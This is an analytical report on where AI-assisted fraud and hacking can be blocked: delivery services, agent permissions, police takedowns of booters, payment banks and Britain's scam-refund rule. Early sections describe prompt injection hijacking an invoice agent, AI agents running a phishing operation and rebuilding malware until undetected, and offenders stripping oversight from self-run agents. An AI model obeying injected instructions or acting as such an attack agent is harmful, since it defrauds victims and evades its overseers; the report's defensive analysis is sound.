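After a chatbot writes a polite reminder for an invoice fraud, the offender still has to send it from an account and get it past the recipient's defences. If it contains a link, someone also has to register the web address and host the page. Other companies run these services, and they can see things that a model's provider normally cannot, such as how many messages an account sent in the last hour or how new the web address is.

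Offenders can automate these scenes but still depend on outside companies. In one Russian espionage operation, Anthropic found AI workflows that researched and registered domain names, configured mail servers, sent phishing emails and monitored for victims who fell for them. The human operators intervened mainly to refine the workflows. The operation still needed a registrar for its domain names and a company to host its servers.

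### What an agent needs in order to act

An AI agent is a model connected to software that carries out the model's instructions. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* explains how this works in coding tools. Developers train the model to write function calls, which are short commands for actions such as saving a file. The software looks for these commands in the model's output, runs them, and sends the model a new request with the relevant files attached. The cycle then repeats.

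A model produces only text, so an agent needs a tool to affect anything outside the conversation. To send an email, it needs a mail tool, a credential (a password, key or token) that the mail service accepts and that permits sending, and a computer to run on. The agent's host can withhold the tool, the tool's owner can limit its use, and the target service can refuse the credential.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on AI agents in 2026. The NCSC warns against giving agents overly broad access to systems, data and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Darktrace, a security company, lists the guidance's main recommendations, including a distinct identity for each agent, limited permissions, monitoring, and a human who can intervene.

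Narrow permissions limit the harm offenders can do by hijacking an honest company's agent. In a prompt injection, the offender hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads and then follows. If an agent that matches invoices to orders can read the accounts but cannot add a payee, a hidden instruction to pay a fraudster fails even if the agent tries to follow it.

Human approval is practical only for a few actions. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. Requiring approval for only four, such as adding a payee or sending a mass mailing, would cut that to eight minutes. The NCSC's guidance also warns that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

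Spending and sending limits work without anyone monitoring activity. With a limit of 500 emails a day, an offender who wants to send 10,000 must wait 20 days or obtain 20 accounts, so the limit is only as strong as the checks on opening an account. Logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened, though they don't block anything by themselves. Reconstruction is easier if each agent has its own identity than if several share an employee's login.

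### Agents that offenders run themselves

The NCSC wrote its guidance for organisations that want to control their own agents. An offender who runs an agent on their own server can remove the approval step, raise the limits and delete the logs. On a supervised platform, the provider sets some of these controls and can see the commands as well as the conversation. This is partly why Anthropic's investigators could reconstruct intrusions carried out through Claude Code.

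Offenders can easily leave supervised platforms. PentAGI, a publicly available framework for automated hacking, gives anyone who downloads it much of the software that Anthropic saw a suspected state-sponsored group use in 2025. The user still has to connect it to a model, but can use an open-weight model or a relay.

The remaining controls are in the systems the agent contacts, such as a mail service's sending limit and the target's own permissions. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the hackers started with a single stolen developer token and gained full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A token limited to one project might have slowed or stopped them, whatever software they were running.

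Criminals who run their own agents also need computers. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate rented ten Amazon servers, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Amazon might have noticed the downloads, but honest researchers also collect apps in bulk. The app stores were better placed to act because they already had the apps and could have run a similar search, then warned the developers.

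Blocks that rely on recognising a particular file lose their value quickly against agents. The Russian operation had agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild it until it went undetected. Each discovery therefore protects defenders for less time than it used to. A sending limit does not have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on recognising anything.

### Who controls delivery

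The table shows what each company could observe from its position, though not all of them look.

| Channel | Who can act | What they can see | Usual way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Mail providers of sender and recipient | Volume, age of the account, complaints | Hijacked mailboxes, many accounts |
| Text messages | Mobile networks, bulk-messaging companies | One text going to many numbers, false sender names | Messaging apps, many SIM cards |
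| Domain names | Registrars, which sell names; registries, which run endings such as .com | The buyer's other names, imitations of a known brand | Another name, perhaps from a registrar abroad |
| Web hosting | Hosting companies and firms that shield websites from attack | The page, its visitors, the customer's other sites | Another host |
| Apps | App-store operators | The code, the payment route, users' complaints | Functions hidden during review |
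| Advertisements | Search engines and social networks | Who paid, whom the advertisement targets, where it leads | A new advertiser account |

Most of these signals are weak on their own, because many honest businesses register a new domain or send a thousand emails in a day. A day-old domain that imitates a bank's name and appears in thousands of emails is much more suspicious, but the evidence is split between the registrar, which sees the name, and the mail provider, which sees the emails. Blocking business email compromise at delivery, as Talos prefers, therefore depends partly on what other companies tell the mail provider. App-store reviewers can also miss what a developer hides, as in the dating-app case.

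Domain names attracted attention early because so many crimes depend on them. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) observed in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* that virtually all internet scams use the domain name system, for instance to take someone who clicks a link in a spam email to the right website. Defenders had been blocking known bad names on users' computers, but by 2011 registrars were under pressure to act instead. A registrar can disable a name for everyone, so millions of potential victims don't each have to install a block. However, this requires the registrar's cooperation and works only until the offender buys another name.

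### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

The best measurements of how long such blocks last come from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which need no AI. The attacker floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, largely to people with little technical skill. A booter typically sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim.

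Researchers run decoy servers that booters try to use in this way, so they can count attacks that no victim reports. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) combined five years of these counts with the running totals that booters publish on their websites. It modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and the upward trend, and found five periods when attacks fell significantly below the expected number, each of which followed a widely reported event.

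| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

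Identifying falls in attacks first and then looking for their causes makes a false match more likely, since there were many police actions and court cases to choose from. Collier and colleagues do not attribute the largest fall to the Mirai sentence, because the effect varied greatly between countries and other disruptions happened around the same time. They found no consistent effect of court cases. Differences between countries support a link between attack levels and some of the other events. After the Webstresser takedown, for example, attacks fell in the United States but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably as reprisals against the Dutch police who had led it.

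From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets, a natural comparison group, grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed within months of the campaign's end. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

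Police then tried a much larger takedown. On 14 December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 another 13. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the results using two sets of decoys, alerts from customers of the network company NETSCOUT, and the totals published by 207 booters, which they collected weekly. The researchers also hosted the page to which police redirected visitors to the seized sites.

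The table shows weekly attacks around the first seizure. The last column gives the percentage difference from the number of attacks expected for the season and trend, converted from Vu and colleagues' published coefficients. Booters make heavy use of UDP, the protocol that attackers exploit when they forge return addresses.

| Source | Before | After | Fall in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys (UDP) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
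| AmpPot decoys (UDP) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT (UDP) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| NETSCOUT (TCP) | 300,000 | 240,000 | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20 to 40 per cent and found that it lasted about six weeks at most. The takedown may not have caused all of it, because attacks often fall around Christmas. At Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the model shows a fall of 37 per cent in the Hopscotch data and 18 per cent in NETSCOUT's UDP data, about the same as after the seizures. The other two sources show no significant fall that Christmas, which is the better evidence that the takedown itself had an effect. The second wave made no clear difference in any of the data.

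Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned. By then operators typically needed two hours to get a newly bought domain working, compared with eight in the first wave, though the numbers are too small for a reliable test. The new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. The total number of attacks still recovered, so customers had presumably found other services or methods.

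The share of the market that police removed fits how long the effect lasted better than the number of domains they seized. They seized 15 domains in 2018, and the effect lasted ten weeks. In 2022 they seized 49, and it lasted about six. The 2018 action closed two of the three largest booters, whereas the two largest in 2022, with more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived. Operators in 2022 could also announce new addresses on Telegram, so losing a domain no longer cut them off from existing customers. The measures with the longest effects, closing the HackForums market and buying search advertisements, changed how customers found a booter or whether they looked for one.

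The NCA also tried to make customers distrust the market by running fake booters that displayed a warning to anyone who registered. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that people who suspect the next service might belong to the police may not sign up. The fake sites had about 7,000 visits in two months. Interest faded after about a week, but forum members warned each other about the sites and talked about arrest more than they had five years earlier.

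Smaller booters often resell the capacity of larger ones. Ten services handled 97 per cent of the automated requests that reached the seized sites, so booters seem to depend more on a few shared servers than on their domains. In a talk on the 2019 study, Collier and colleagues suggested targeting the people who manage those servers, who need some technical skill but do tedious, low-status work. Reseller relays for AI models likewise depend more on their accounts than on their websites. If relays respond to domain seizures as booters did, each would lose a day or two of operation and some of its customers.

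### Protecting the target

The target can also block a crime. Ife and colleagues compare passwords, firewalls and antivirus software to locks and fences, and software updates to keeping a building in good repair. These measures work whatever tools the intruder uses, which became more important in the autumn of 2026.

On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a statement on attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September across several sectors. The attackers were using frameworks designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency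 Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that the agents tried one internet-facing service after another, and that some attacks caused downtime while others gave intruders a foothold for later.

The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. That compares well with refusals, which an attacker can avoid by running an open model. There is similar evidence from security tests in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

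But the NCSC's judgement is about what an organisation could prevent if it did everything it should, and many organisations fall well short of that. Refusals would likewise have a perfect record only if nobody could trick the model. The agency can also judge only the attacks it knows about. It described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so its evidence may miss quieter attacks.

The advice became more demanding a week later, on 1 December, when the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had by then solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security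 updates within hours. A small business without technical staff will struggle to update that quickly. Exposing fewer systems is easier to sustain, since an agent on the internet cannot directly attack a service it cannot reach.

### Where these controls fail

Many of the services that offenders need have mostly honest customers. Cloudflare shields websites from attack, and its customers include both ordinary businesses and booters. Booters use it to hide where they are hosted and to keep competitors from knocking them offline. A sign-up rule strict enough to exclude every booter would also exclude many honest customers. Cloudflare can act on a specific site once somebody supplies evidence, and it helped redirect the domains seized in 2022, but gathering that evidence took test purchases and weekly monitoring.

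Offenders can also deliver an attack through a service the victim already trusts. The Russian operation broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed their settings to send guests' traffic to its own servers, which showed the guests fake prompts to install malware. Mail providers could not have stopped this attack because it didn't use email. Only the Wi-Fi companies and the hotels could have noticed the changed settings.

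Those who could act often have little reason to. A registrar earns money from each name it sells and loses little when a stranger receives a phishing email. Targets have a stronger incentive, but they don't bear the whole loss either. When ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software company, they took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, who had no say in how much it spent on security. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Making companies liable for their customers' losses would strengthen their incentive, but it might also lead them to turn away small or unusual customers who seem risky.

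Providers abroad may ignore a request. In the first wave of booter takedowns, 88 per cent of the seized domains were registered in the United States, where the FBI could act, compared with 69 per cent in the second wave. Police left one booter out of the first wave because its domains and hosting were both outside the United States. Language differences can also limit the effect of a takedown. Attacks on French targets hardly changed after the FBI's action in 2018, possibly because French-speaking customers used different booters.

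A booter that moves abroad still has to attract customers, and a search engine can make that harder without the host's help. The NCA sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have almost disappeared from search results. The same approach could work against relays that advertise openly, but it would not stop a fraudster who writes to victims directly.

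## Blocking payment and cash-out

A fraudster who writes to victims directly does not need a search engine, but still has to collect the money. This usually requires accounts at banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and those companies can sometimes stop a payment whether or not a chatbot wrote the fraudster's messages.

### From the victim's payment to spendable money

In an invoice fraud, the victim enters the account details the fraudster supplied and authorises a transfer. British banks call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam, because the customer sends the money deliberately but under a false belief. The money reaches a mule's account almost at once. Whoever controls that account splits it among other mules, and somebody withdraws it as cash, spends it on goods or sends it abroad.

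Romance-baiting syndicates take longer. Senior operators sign the victim up to a fake trading platform. A worker interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said a copy of such a platform cost a little over $200, so obtaining one is hardly an obstacle. Typically the victim pays money into an account at a genuine exchange, buys coins and sends them to a wallet (an address that holds cryptocurrency) controlled by the syndicate. The platform displays invented gains, and the operators often let the victim withdraw small sums of real money. After the victim has made larger deposits, the operators block withdrawals by citing invented fees or "system errors" until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

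| Step | Bank-transfer fraud | Cryptocurrency investment fraud | Who could still stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim pays | Transfer to an account the fraudster names | Transfer to the victim's own exchange account, then a purchase of coins | The victim's bank; the exchange, before the coins leave |
| The money arrives | A mule's account | The syndicate's wallet | The mule's bank; for some coins, the company that issues them |
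| It is split and moved | More mule accounts | A chain of wallets | Any later bank or issuer that gets a warning in time |
| It is converted | Cash, goods or a transfer abroad | Sale of the coins for ordinary money | The bank or exchange that pays out |

Money is hard to recover once it has left the victim's account. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, covers the first year of a rule that makes payment firms refund victims. Victims' banks and other payment firms recovered only 16 per cent of the value of the claims they had to refund, and recovered nothing in 72 per cent of those claims. Blocking the first transfer is therefore worth much more than trying to trace the money later.

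### The banks behind spam

The best evidence that payment can be a bottleneck comes from spam email, a trade that needed no AI. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) studied the sale of pills, replica watches and pirated software through spam. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, worked out which sales programme was behind each site, and bought goods from the programmes. For 76 purchases, they learned which bank had accepted the card payment. As *Understanding eWhoring* points out, this is very similar to writing a crime script, and it allowed the researchers to compare scenes directly.

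Only 13 banks appeared in the purchases, and three of them served the sellers of more than 95 per cent of the goods advertised. Other scenes were also concentrated. For example, one Russian registrar had sold almost 40 per cent of the domain names. But sellers could buy a new name for under a dollar. A new merchant account, which lets a shop take card payments, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such business. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

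They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators could use test purchases to update the blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks. Instead, Visa tightened its rules and brand owners began to complain about individual merchant accounts. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit of its own product, find out which account had taken the money and report it. Visa could then fine the bank.

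In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results using 429 successful orders placed with 40 sales programmes over two years. Nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what the researchers found when they next made a purchase after an account went out of use, with and without a complaint.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
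|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints drove pharmacies to other banks but did not make them more likely to stop taking payments. Software sellers seem to have fared worse, though six accounts out of 16 is a small number. McCoy and colleagues also followed the sellers' announcements and forums, where one member wrote in late 2011 that all the software programmes had closed. They attribute the difference to the persistence of one software company, which had pursued every programme and then each new account the programmes opened, while the complaints against pharmacies were less thorough.

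Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back a tenth of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller who loses an account is likely to lose that money too, even if they find another bank. In many cases, the loss could exceed $1 million.

Sellers also found ways round the complaints. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds to complain. Pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of their payments carrying a false category rose from about a tenth in 2010 to nearly 70 per cent in the last two months of the study. Others demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, and by 2016, according to McCoy (2016), rogue payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. But screening also drives away real customers. After one pharmacy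 programme began asking for photo identification, a marketer who worked for it said only about a tenth of orders went through.

### Why account thieves need mules

Account thieves depend on mules because American banks refund and reverse unauthorised transfers. Florêncio and Herley explain that if transfers were irreversible and untraceable, any customer could send money to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore have to keep password-only transfers reversible. For irreversible transactions, such as a Western Union payment or a cash withdrawal, they require a signature, identification, or a card and PIN used in front of a camera.

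Florêncio and Herley work through a theft of $9,000 in which the mule forwards the money and keeps a commission of 10 per cent:

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule, who often thought the job was real. If the mule cannot pay, a bank takes the loss.

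Most mules handle a single transfer because banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. Bank passwords are much easier to get than mules. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 of them in ten days, and thieves would need about 300,000 mules a year to use every password collected at that rate.

The reasoning behind this argument is stronger than the measurements. Nobody counted the mules, and the estimate of how many more stolen passwords there were than mules came from Cisco, which sells security products. Florêncio and Herley name banks' own fraud detection as another possible bottleneck. This hardly matters for choosing where to intervene, because under either explanation it is better to block the crime at the bank than at the theft of the password.

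### What carries over to instant transfers and cryptocurrency

The spam studies apply most directly to offenders who sell something. The studio behind the AI dating apps charged users through in-app purchases and outside payment processors, so an investigator could buy more messages and see which account received the payment. The same method should work for reseller relays that accept cards.

Such sellers can ask customers to pay in cryptocurrency instead, but many customers won't. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) used the leaked customer database of vDOS, a booter that switched from regulated payment processors to Bitcoin after researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal. They found that customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to start paying in Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues had also found that software sellers who tried Bitcoin had no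 success.

An awkward payment method that would deter somebody shopping for pirated software may delay a romance-baiting victim by only a few hours. The victim believes they are investing, and the fraudster can coach them through each step of buying cryptocurrency.

Mule accounts also differ from merchant accounts. They are mostly personal accounts at ordinary banks, so there is no short list of complicit banks to cut off, and a fraudster who receives instant transfers may need each account for only a few minutes. Florêncio and Herley's argument concerns transfers that the customer never authorised, so it does not cover APP scams, in which the victim authorises the payment. Unless a rule says otherwise, the victim of an APP scam bears the loss, so the bank has less reason to make the transfer reversible.

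Some concentration remains, however. Before the British refund rule, scam money's share of incoming payments was 25 to 40 times as high at the worst-affected payment firms as at the least-affected. Mules could presumably open or use accounts more easily at some firms. A regulator could at least see which firms to press, although fraudsters could have moved to others.

### Payee checks and compulsory refunds in Britain

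A payee-name check compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. Britain's largest banking groups introduced one, called Confirmation of Payee, from 2020, and it soon covered around 90 per cent of transfers. It is well suited to stopping invoice fraud, in which the victim means to pay a known supplier but the account belongs to a money mule. It is much weaker if the fraudster gives the mule's real name with a plausible explanation, and useless when victims pay into their own exchange accounts, where the name matches. Its effect is hard to isolate because most of the coverage was already in place before the period Frontier Economics studied.

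The refund rule took effect in October 2024. Payment firms must normally refund losses from an APP scam within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, in most cases, transfers between a customer's own accounts. A firm can also refuse to refund customers who were not careful enough, unless they are vulnerable.

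Scammers received less money and victims got more of their losses back, two improvements that public discussion often confuses. The value of scams fell by about 21 per cent compared with 2023, or £73 million a year. For each £1 million that customers sent, £116 went to scammers, down from £181. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent, which was worth £39 million a year to victims. Refunds move the loss from victims to payment firms and take nothing from the criminals.

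Refund rates also depend on which losses are counted. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88 per cent of losses, or £316 million, in the rule's first 18 months. But victims made about 438,300 claims in that time, and nearly a third of those claims were outside the rule. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, counts a wider range of cases and reports a refund rate of 62 per cent for the first half of 2025.

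Seers (2026) reported UK Finance data showing that APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. This also seems to contradict the fall in losses, largely because UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reported that investment fraud rose by 40 per cent to £221.5 million, and this rise accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase. Many of those victims probably paid before the refund rule existed, so the increase is poor evidence about the effect of either the rule or the AI use mentioned in City AM's headline.

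To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. This excludes many long investment and romance scams, where weeks of AI-written conversation would help scammers most, so the evaluation cannot show whether the rule reduced them. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but they had been rising since well before the rule.

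It is also uncertain how much of the measured fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no control group. The best evidence that it had an effect is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some did not cut them at all. Part of this gap would have appeared anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to have a more ordinary one next. Interviews with the firms make it more credible that the rule contributed. One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

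Firms spent an estimated £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration because of the rule. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in scams leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If slow-to-report scams fell at the same rate as the others, the net benefit would be £18 million higher. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in scam payments abroad, the net benefit would be between −£4 million and £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is probably positive, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

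### Who bears the loss

A company is more likely to use a control if it bears the loss that the control prevents. Suppose a bank could spend £1 million on monitoring that stops £3 million of scam money a year from reaching mules among its customers. If victims and other banks bear all the losses, the bank gains nothing by paying for the monitoring. If the bank must refund half, it saves £1.5 million and has a reason to pay.

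Before October 2024, British firms generally paid nothing when stolen money went into a mule's account with them. The liability introduced that month had its clearest effect on controls over incoming payments. One bank that already refunded its own customers said it would not otherwise have made major changes "on the mule side" at that time. Publishing firms' fraud records, which the regulator began doing in 2023, apparently had less effect than the liability. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but Frontier Economics found little sign that publication changed what they did.

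Splitting the cost between the banks can discourage worthwhile monitoring. If the monitoring in the example cost £2 million, it would still prevent more in losses than it cost, but the receiving bank would save only £1.5 million and might not buy it. The sending bank would also save £1.5 million, but it cannot install a system inside another company. Making the receiving bank fully liable would solve that problem but leave the sending bank with little reason to warn its customers.

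Companies outside the payment system pay nothing under the rule. About 69 per cent of APP scams begin on online platforms, accounting for 30 per cent of losses, and another 12 per cent begin with calls or texts, accounting for 31 per cent of losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds help victims without stopping fraud, and that the communications regulator Ofcom should impose tougher duties on the largest platforms. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but their argument follows the same logic as the rule that binds them. That logic extends to AI providers, which do not pay for scams their models helped to write. However, a platform that carries a fraudulent advertisement can usually see more of the fraud than an AI provider whose model polished a sentence of it.

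### Holding payments and freezing coins

Holding a suspicious payment gives a bank time to question the customer. In an invoice fraud, an hour's delay may be enough, because one call to the real supplier reveals the fraud. A romance-baiting victim, who has often had weeks of friendly messages and a successful withdrawal, may wait until the hold ends. Staff at British payment firms said they had to talk to such customers directly to "break the spell". British firms introduced holds alongside better monitoring and new warnings, so it is unclear how much the holds contributed to the fall in scams.

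In 2025, Singapore passed a law that lets police order banks to restrict a person's transfers, even if the person objects, when police believe that person is about to pay a scammer. Such an order can protect someone who would ignore a warning. It also overrides an adult's decision about their own money, so it needs better evidence than an ordinary hold.

Once the victim has bought cryptocurrency, the bank has no control over it. The exchange can delay the withdrawal to an outside wallet, and it may know that other victims have sent coins to the same address. Once the coins leave the exchange, companies that issue stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, can generally freeze those held at a particular address, but nobody can do this with bitcoin. A freeze has to come before the syndicate moves or swaps the tokens, and victims benefit only if somebody then returns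 the money.

Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. The total value of frozen coins is a poor measure of success, because it might rise when issuers act faster or only when there is more stolen money to find. A better measure would be the share of reported losses that victims get back, together with the time between the report and the freeze.

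### The burden on honest customers

Payment holds share a problem with classifiers, because fraud is so rare that most of what they stop is honest. In Britain, scams account for £116 of every £1 million in payments. Suppose a bank holds the riskiest £1,000 of each £1 million and catches half of the scam money. It stops £58 of fraud and delays £942 of honest payments, or about £16 for every £1 of fraud. The delay may be acceptable if the bank releases honest payments within hours, but much less so if it makes a house purchase fall through.

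Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and saw no clear drop in the use of instant transfers. It did not estimate the cost of the delays, which the regulator had earlier estimated at £6–25 million a year for consumers. A cost near the top of that range would cancel most or all of the rule's net benefit of £17–29 million.

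Wrongly closing an account can do more harm than delaying a payment, since the customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. Liability gives firms an incentive to close accounts too readily, because a firm pays half the refund when it keeps a mule as a customer but little or nothing when it turns away somebody honest. Some people interviewed for the evaluation feared that firms would stop serving riskier customers. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring firms to hold the suspicious payment instead of closing the account, give reasons and decide appeals quickly. Having to compensate customers for wrongful closures would also give firms a financial reason to avoid such closures.

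Compulsory refunds might also make customers careless or tempt them to invent scams. Florêncio and Herley's reasoning suggests that invented scams are a real danger, because British firms must now refund payments that they can seldom reverse. So far, firms have rejected only 0.5 per cent of claims by value as false, though a few suspect more false claims than they can prove. There is no sign that people have become less careful, and in January 2025 only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule.

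### Harm before the payment, and AI-recruited mules

A block at payment comes after the fraudster has deceived the victim. In a romance-baiting scam, the victim may lose what felt like a close relationship even if the bank saves all their money. A refund does not repair that loss either. In a survey cited by Frontier Economics, 85 per cent of APP scam victims reported long-term effects. A refusal or a deleted profile could in principle spare the victim the whole experience, an advantage that a comparison of financial losses would miss. But blocked payments also protect future victims if they make the scam less profitable. Frontier Economics estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year after the refund rule, which, on the survey's figure, would spare some 29,600 people such effects.

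AI could weaken banks' checks on new accounts as well as make mules easier to recruit. Florêncio and Herley could assume that opening an American bank account meant going to a branch with a government document. Many banks now open accounts online, where an offender may use a stolen identity or a faked face. If accounts become easy enough for offenders to open, mules will no longer be the bottleneck.

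Banks can respond by freezing mule accounts after fewer transfers. A gang with 200 accounts can make 1,000 transfers if the bank freezes each account after five. If AI lets the gang recruit twice as many mules but the bank freezes each account after two transfers, the 400 accounts handle only 800. Banks can identify these accounts by monitoring how money moves through them, which can catch mules who passed the identity check honestly as well as those who faked it. This monitoring cannot stop the first transfer, though, so a gang that needs only one large payment from each victim can still use every account once.

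## Checking whether crime fell or moved

A bank that starts freezing mule accounts sooner will probably see less stolen money pass through them, whether the gangs are stealing less or have moved to a competitor's accounts. To find out which, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the measure and check whether crime rose elsewhere.

### Where crime can go

Displacement occurs when offenders respond to a block by changing their method, target, place, time or type of crime. Guerette (2009) names each type in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police. If a bank's checks stop a gang that sends false invoices by email, the gang could telephone with a cloned voice (tactical displacement), target sports clubs instead of firms (target) or use accounts at another bank (spatial). It could also send its invoices late on Fridays, when fewer staff are checking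 (temporal), or take up romance scams (offence). If police arrest the gang and a rival takes over its trade, Guerette calls that replacement, because no offender has changed their behaviour.

Diffusion of benefits is a fall in crime beyond the targets a measure was meant to protect. Offenders may overestimate how far the measure reaches, or decide that the crime is no longer worth the trouble. For example, a fraudster who cannot tell which banks put suspicious payments on hold may also avoid some that don't.

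Displacement can still leave people better off. If a gang used to take $50,000 from each victim and now takes $500 in gift cards, criminologists call the displacement benign. They call it malign if the new crime does more harm than the old one.

### A net effect in small numbers

Suppose a bank starts holding suspicious transfers. An evaluator counts invoice frauds against its customers in the six months before and after the change, and does the same at similar banks that don't hold transfers. The evaluator also counts gift-card frauds against the first bank's customers, since offenders might switch to those.

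| | Before | After | Expected without the holds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice frauds, bank with holds | 200 | 120 | 220 | 100 fewer |
| Gift-card frauds, same customers | 100 | 130 | 110 | 20 more |
| Invoice frauds, comparison banks | 400 | 440 | – | – |

Fraud at the comparison banks grew by 10 per cent, so the evaluator assumes that the other two counts would have grown by 10 per cent as well. The holds prevented 100 invoice frauds and 20 gift-card frauds took their place, which leaves a net effect of 80. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the general version:

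Total net effect = [R₁ × (C₂/C₁) − R₂] + [D₁ × (C₂/C₁) − D₂]

R is the count where the measure applies, D is the count where crime might move, and C is the count in the comparison group. The number 1 marks counts from before the measure and 2 marks counts from after. Without a comparison group, the evaluator would have seen 80 fewer invoice frauds and 30 more gift-card frauds, and estimated a net reduction of only 50.

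A related figure, the weighted displacement quotient, divides the change in D by the change in R, after scaling both to the comparison group. Here it is −0.2, so displacement cancelled a fifth of the gain. A quotient below −1 means that displacement outweighs the gain, and a positive quotient indicates diffusion.

Counts this small also vary by chance. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) explains that the quotient does not allow confidence intervals, and offers a simpler statistic that does. If the frauds in the example occurred independently, a 95 per cent interval for the net effect would run from about 14 to 146. The true interval is probably wider, because one gang can commit dozens of the frauds.
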